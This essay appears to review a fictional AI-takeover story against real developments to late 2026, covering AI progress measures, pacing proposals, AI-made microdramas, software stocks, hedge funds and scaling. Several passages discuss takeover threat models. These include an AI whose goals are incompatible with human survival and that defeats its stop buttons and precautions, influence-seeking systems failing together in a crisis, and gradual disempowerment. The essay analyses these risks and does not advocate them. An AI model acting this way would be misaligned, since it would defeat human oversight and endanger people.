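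OpenAI also had some warning. Before releasing Astra, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" in its safety framework. That level covers, among other things, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

These results partly support both Shah and Harris. The danger first appeared in a simulation, where nobody got hurt, and there had been a milder sign of it in April. But the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100% between one OpenAI model and a later one, sooner than the testers expected. The warnings came from people who were looking for a particular ability. Nobody could have learned about that ability from share prices or sales of AI products, which fits what the reconstructed argument says about visible change.

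Some evidence also points to a jump in how fast AI improves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before the later stages of training, predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

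If AI doing AI research caused this, it could be an early sign of the kind of explosion in Harris's story. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had instead failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and used spare compute. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing. That would be a small case of the compute overhang that worried OpenAI's leaders in the 2023 post. Whichever explanation is right, outsiders saw the figures only in November, about nine months after the break. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had hesitated to publish them because they help competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

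Whether there was a jump at all depends on the measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of overall capability show no matching break. Capability can also differ when loss does not. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist reads one index of overall capability as showing that the rate of progress doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, and was roughly constant before and after each change.

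*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that none of these scales can measure how large a jump was. They can rank models, but an extra point need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The invented example has this problem too, since its progress is a leap in the success rate and a straight line in the log-odds. This weakens any general claim that AI progress is continuous or discontinuous. It matters less for warnings, which mainly depend on whether people find out in time that a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

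### Do warnings buy time?

A warning is useful only if people use the time it gives them. Pachocki has proposed that each AI company set limits based on loss and other measures, and cross a limit only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted drawbacks, including that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. In the invented example's terms, the proposal would replace tenfold steps with doublings, but only along one of the routes to a more capable model.

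The safety case in the 2023 post depends on the leading companies slowing down together once a test reveals a dangerous ability. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would make its own commitment, so a company that refused could overtake the others while they waited.

Even a pause that everyone joined might gain less time than it seems to. A commenter on the 2023 post guessed that it would gain six months now but lose three months later, presumably because chips would keep improving while work on algorithms stopped. By the post's reasoning, the later months are more valuable.

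### Losing control without a final event

Harris's world ends in an instant, but in part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, things go wrong gradually. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and much worse at goals like helping that voter work out what is true. Companies use more and more powerful AI to pursue profit, and police forces use it to pursue low crime figures, but these measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. People fix the problems for a while, until the system is too complicated for them to follow. Because many are getting richer, people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognises the problem. A country that slows down also falls behind its rivals.

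The middle of Harris's story already resembles a gradual loss of control. TikTok's algorithm maximises viewing time, people sleep badly, and regulators win a settlement that changes nothing. Harris could have left out Codex 4, let these trends continue, and still ended the story with people no longer in control.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), makes a related argument about whole societies. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, create, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens and people lose influence, even if no AI plots against them and AI capabilities never jump suddenly. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape the laws that might have protected those workers.

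In both accounts, a slow takeoff gives people time but perhaps no warning, so Shah's hope that people will learn from early failures is less reassuring. Part II of Christiano's essay does end suddenly, when influence-seeking AI systems fail together during a war or another crisis, but it raises another problem for that hope. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without a clear warning shot they may not agree to an expensive response. Christiano thought fast progress would make all these problems worse, but even a takeoff lasting several years scared him.

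## How much of the story's economic picture has come about?

Harris described a sequence of events without a timeline, so no event can be late. The only clue to dates is a mention of iOS 19, the iPhone software due in 2025, which Apple renumbered and released as iOS 26. By that point in the story, the social networks have moved to synthetic content and the Supreme Court has ruled on Google's software generator. Taken literally, the story puts these events too early, but Harris had no strong view on dates. In the comments, he only thought it plausible that ByteDance would build a language model larger than GPT-3 within about 24 months, or by September 2023. It is fairer to ask which events had happened by December 2026, and those that had not may still happen.

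### Posts and videos

AI has taken over at least one popular kind of entertainment, the Chinese microdrama. These short fictional serials run on social media and use cliffhangers to push viewers to pay for more episodes. Gizmodo's *As That Whole 'Tilly Norwood' Thing Peters Out* cites a Chinese trade association's count of 128,000 microdramas produced in the first quarter of 2026, 95% of them with AI. On Douyin, the app where Harris's synthetics first appear, AI-generated titles took 89 of the top 100 places in the animation category in May.

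The reason is cost, as in the story. Manghe, a company in Wuhan, makes an AI drama for a third of the cost of a filmed one and in a fifth of the time. Another producer, Zeelin, says its dramas cost a tenth as much as filmed ones. Some background actors near the Hengdian studios told Japanese television that their work had disappeared.

ByteDance supplies some of the tools. Its research team launched a new video model on 31 July 2026, described in ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The model produces 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass, and users can extend the result to several minutes.

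The 95% is a share of titles, though, and cheap titles can be released in large numbers without anyone watching them. The Douyin ranking is a better measure of popularity, but it covers only animation, while in the story the same thing happens on every large social network. Manghe also relies on teams of seven or eight people at computers to make its dramas, and every viewer of a drama sees the same version. So this part of the story has partly come about. Harris picked the right company and format, but super-personalization hasn't happened yet.

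Kokotajlo objected early on that AI would have to be close to human level before it could crowd out human creators. For these dramas, a video generator steered by a few people was enough. His objection may still hold for fully automated production.

### Software on request

In early 2026, investors began to fear roughly what Harris had described. They sold software shares, and sold faster after Anthropic released tools that made complex legal, sales and marketing tasks easier (Herbert 2026, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*). Some people called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse".

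The shares then recovered. Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, found that one software fund was up 41% by mid-October, enough to reverse a 29% fall. Investors were raising their expectations of the companies' earnings, according to Sunil (2026) in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*. By late November, the software companies in the S&P 500 were slightly down for the year as a group but had outperformed the chipmakers.

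Individual companies differed widely from the average. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had lost 58% by then, and Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 30%. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89%, because AI-driven hacking had become a serious worry. Investors told Herbert that the safer companies had large customer bases and private data that AI could not easily copy.

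In Harris's story, Salesforce is similarly protected because its big customers find it hard to leave. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) counted Salesforce among the companies thriving with AI. This is consistent with the fall in its share price, which reflects expected profits for many years ahead, because customers who can't leave this year may leave later.

Google has not become the seller of cheap, made-to-order business software that it is in the story. In November 2025 it announced that its search could write small interactive tools in answer to a query, such as a calculator for comparing mortgages. Google's search writes software on request in the story too, but on a much larger scale, and people don't pay monthly subscriptions for tools like mortgage calculators. The stock market has also not followed the story, in which the technology giants double the S&P 500 in a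 year. In November 2026 the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 20% below its recent peak.

Harris's story also has companies with huge existing audiences taking most of the initiative, and it includes no general-purpose chatbot. Similarly, the essayist Gwern Branwen predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the tech giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a 2025 note, he called this "the most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT, a somewhat improved model with a more convenient interface, became so popular that the giants rushed to respond. Harris was right that they would deploy AI widely, but a smaller company forced them to do it.

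### Hedge funds

AI has not ruined the established hedge funds. In 2026 up to the end of November, Citadel's main fund returned 15.3%, Point72 returned 11.2% and Millennium returned 6.6%, while Balyasny lost 1.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*.

Medallion, the fund that starts losing money in the story, belongs to Renaissance Technologies. Two other Renaissance funds had gained 12.3% and 22.4% by the end of October, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. They are separate from Medallion and may do much better or worse. But October was a useful test, because hedge funds as a whole lost 1.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds lose 1.2% in October as macro strategies slump, Citco finds*. In the story, the funds that trade most often do worst, but in October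 many funds that trade by mathematical model lost only about 1%, less than funds that rely on human judgement about companies and economies.

Losses in China came closer to the story's pattern. In July 2026 about nine in ten Chinese quantitative funds, which trade using mathematical models, lost money. Nine funds run by one firm, High-Flyer, each fell by more than 20% that month, according to Li (2026), *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*.

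The cause seems to have been different, though. In the story, Medallion loses to one trader who is better than everybody else. Many of the Chinese funds were following the same strategy of buying shares that were already rising. When the market turned, their models all produced sell signals, and the sales pushed prices down further and set off more selling. High-Flyer was among the losers, although it had been a pioneer of AI trading in China.

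The story's most accurate prediction about finance also involves High-Flyer. In the story, secretive hedge funds are rumoured to be spending heavily on ever larger models. In July 2023, almost two years after Harris published the story, High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used the firm's resources to set up DeepSeek, now one of China's leading AI laboratories. Huxiu's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026) describes this as using profits from AI trading to pay for AI research.

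DeepSeek has not behaved like a secretive fund, however. It made its R1 model freely available in January 2025, and it no longer relies on trading profits alone. Huxiu's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang. In the summer it was seeking another 50 billion.

### OpenAI's owner and the price of a training run

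Microsoft did not buy OpenAI. In the restructuring the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company. OpenAI's non-profit foundation received about 26% and kept the power to appoint the board. Harris was closer on the motive, since OpenAI did need a richer partner to pay for compute. It got the money by selling a stake and agreeing to buy Microsoft's cloud services.

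The price of Codex 4, over $10 billion in compute for a single model, is harder to check because companies seldom publish their training costs. In 2022 Branwen expected $10 million runs to become an ordinary expense, and Codex 4 costs over a thousand times that. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had been growing about 2.4 times a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, it would take a little over two and a half more years to grow tenfold, reaching $10 billion around 2029 or 2030.

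This probably hasn't happened yet, though spending may have grown faster than a two-year-old trend would suggest. DeepSeek's entire first funding round was worth roughly $7.5 billion, less than the cost of Codex 4.

### Jobs

Harris withdrew his one prediction about employment, a surge in unemployment claims, after Kokotajlo questioned it. The background actors near Hengdian are losing work, much as the story's human creators lose their audiences, but their occupation is too small to have much effect on a national unemployment rate.

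AI could also do many workers real harm without causing a surge in unemployment claims, because someone who moves to a worse job may never claim unemployment benefit. Harris first included such a surge in his story, and he was probably right to delete it.

### Is scale enough?

The rule in Harris's prologue combines three claims: scale makes AI much more capable, simple architectures beat sophisticated ones, and cleaning the data hardly matters. The first has held up best. On the second, Branwen was once interested in using computers to search for better network designs, but concluded by 2022 that such searches had wasted compute that would have been better used on a bigger standard model. This is close to Harris's view that clever design mostly slows researchers down.

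But the simplest designs did not become the most widely used. The transformer, the standard design behind language models, uses a mechanism called attention to relate each word in a text to the others. Some researchers tried removing attention and keeping only plain layers of artificial neurons. In 2025 Branwen noted that such networks were surprisingly competitive in research but still distinctly inferior, and that nobody used them in practice. Many leading models had meanwhile become more complicated. They were divided into many small "experts", only some of which were active at any moment.

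Scale also couldn't help until researchers had made some clever design changes. In a deep network, a signal passes through dozens of layers. If it grows 10% stronger at each layer, it is about 14,000 times as strong after 100 layers, and if it grows 10% weaker, almost nothing is left. Either way, the network can't learn properly. Researchers had to invent ways to keep signals at a steady size, and better training procedures, before bigger networks were reliably better. Harris's rule allows for this to some extent, since he wrote that cleverness stops helping only past a certain point.

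Harris's claim about data has proved the least accurate. He assumed that a large enough network learns to separate signal from noise by itself, but what counts as signal depends on what the developers want. A network trained on the whole web gets better at predicting the web, including celebrity gossip and the style of internet forums. It also gets better at research mathematics, but slowly, because the web contains little of it. Developers therefore choose their training text carefully, pay experts to write worked examples, and use existing models to generate more. Partly for this reason, some small models now outperform much larger ones from a few years ago.

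Reinforcement learning complicates the picture further, since it explains much of the gap in capability between the two OpenAI models that Lorica compared. It is partly another form of scaling because it uses a lot of compute, but somebody also has to build suitable tasks with a reliable way of checking the answers. Harris anticipated some of this by having Codex 4 learn from self-play and human feedback as well as from text, which is closer to real practice in 2026 than the prologue's rule.

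Reinforcement learning also supports Harris's idea that AI advances first where feedback is fastest. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so software is one of the easiest subjects for reinforcement learning. By that reasoning, AI should have become good at programming at least as early as it took over short videos, but Harris put the videos first.

### Why the hits lend little support to the ending

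The economic half of the story assumes that AI becomes good enough to sell and that companies use it wherever it brings in money. The ending also assumes that AI research leads to an intelligence explosion, that the resulting system has a goal incompatible with human survival, that precautions fail to stop it, and that it can find a way to kill everyone. Cheap microdramas and a hedge fund's AI laboratory are evidence about the economic assumptions, but they would look much the same even if every precaution worked.

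Such evidence should change anyone's mind only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that the economic predictions that came true had a 60% chance of doing so in a world heading for catastrophe and a 50% chance in a world that is not. Their coming true then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 60/50, or 1.2. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9, and the probability rises from 10% to just under 12%.

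The story's wrong predictions deserve equally little weight. Citadel's good year is no reason to think that a future AI would be easy to contain, and Microsoft's failure to buy OpenAI has almost no bearing on whether Codex 4's stop buttons would work.

The two halves do share the assumption that more compute keeps producing more capable AI. If scaling had stalled after GPT-3, neither half would be plausible. Scaling's success since then makes it more likely that someone will build a system as powerful as the one in the ending, which is why the invented numbers above slightly favour catastrophe. But that success isn't evidence of what such a system would want or whether anyone could stop it.
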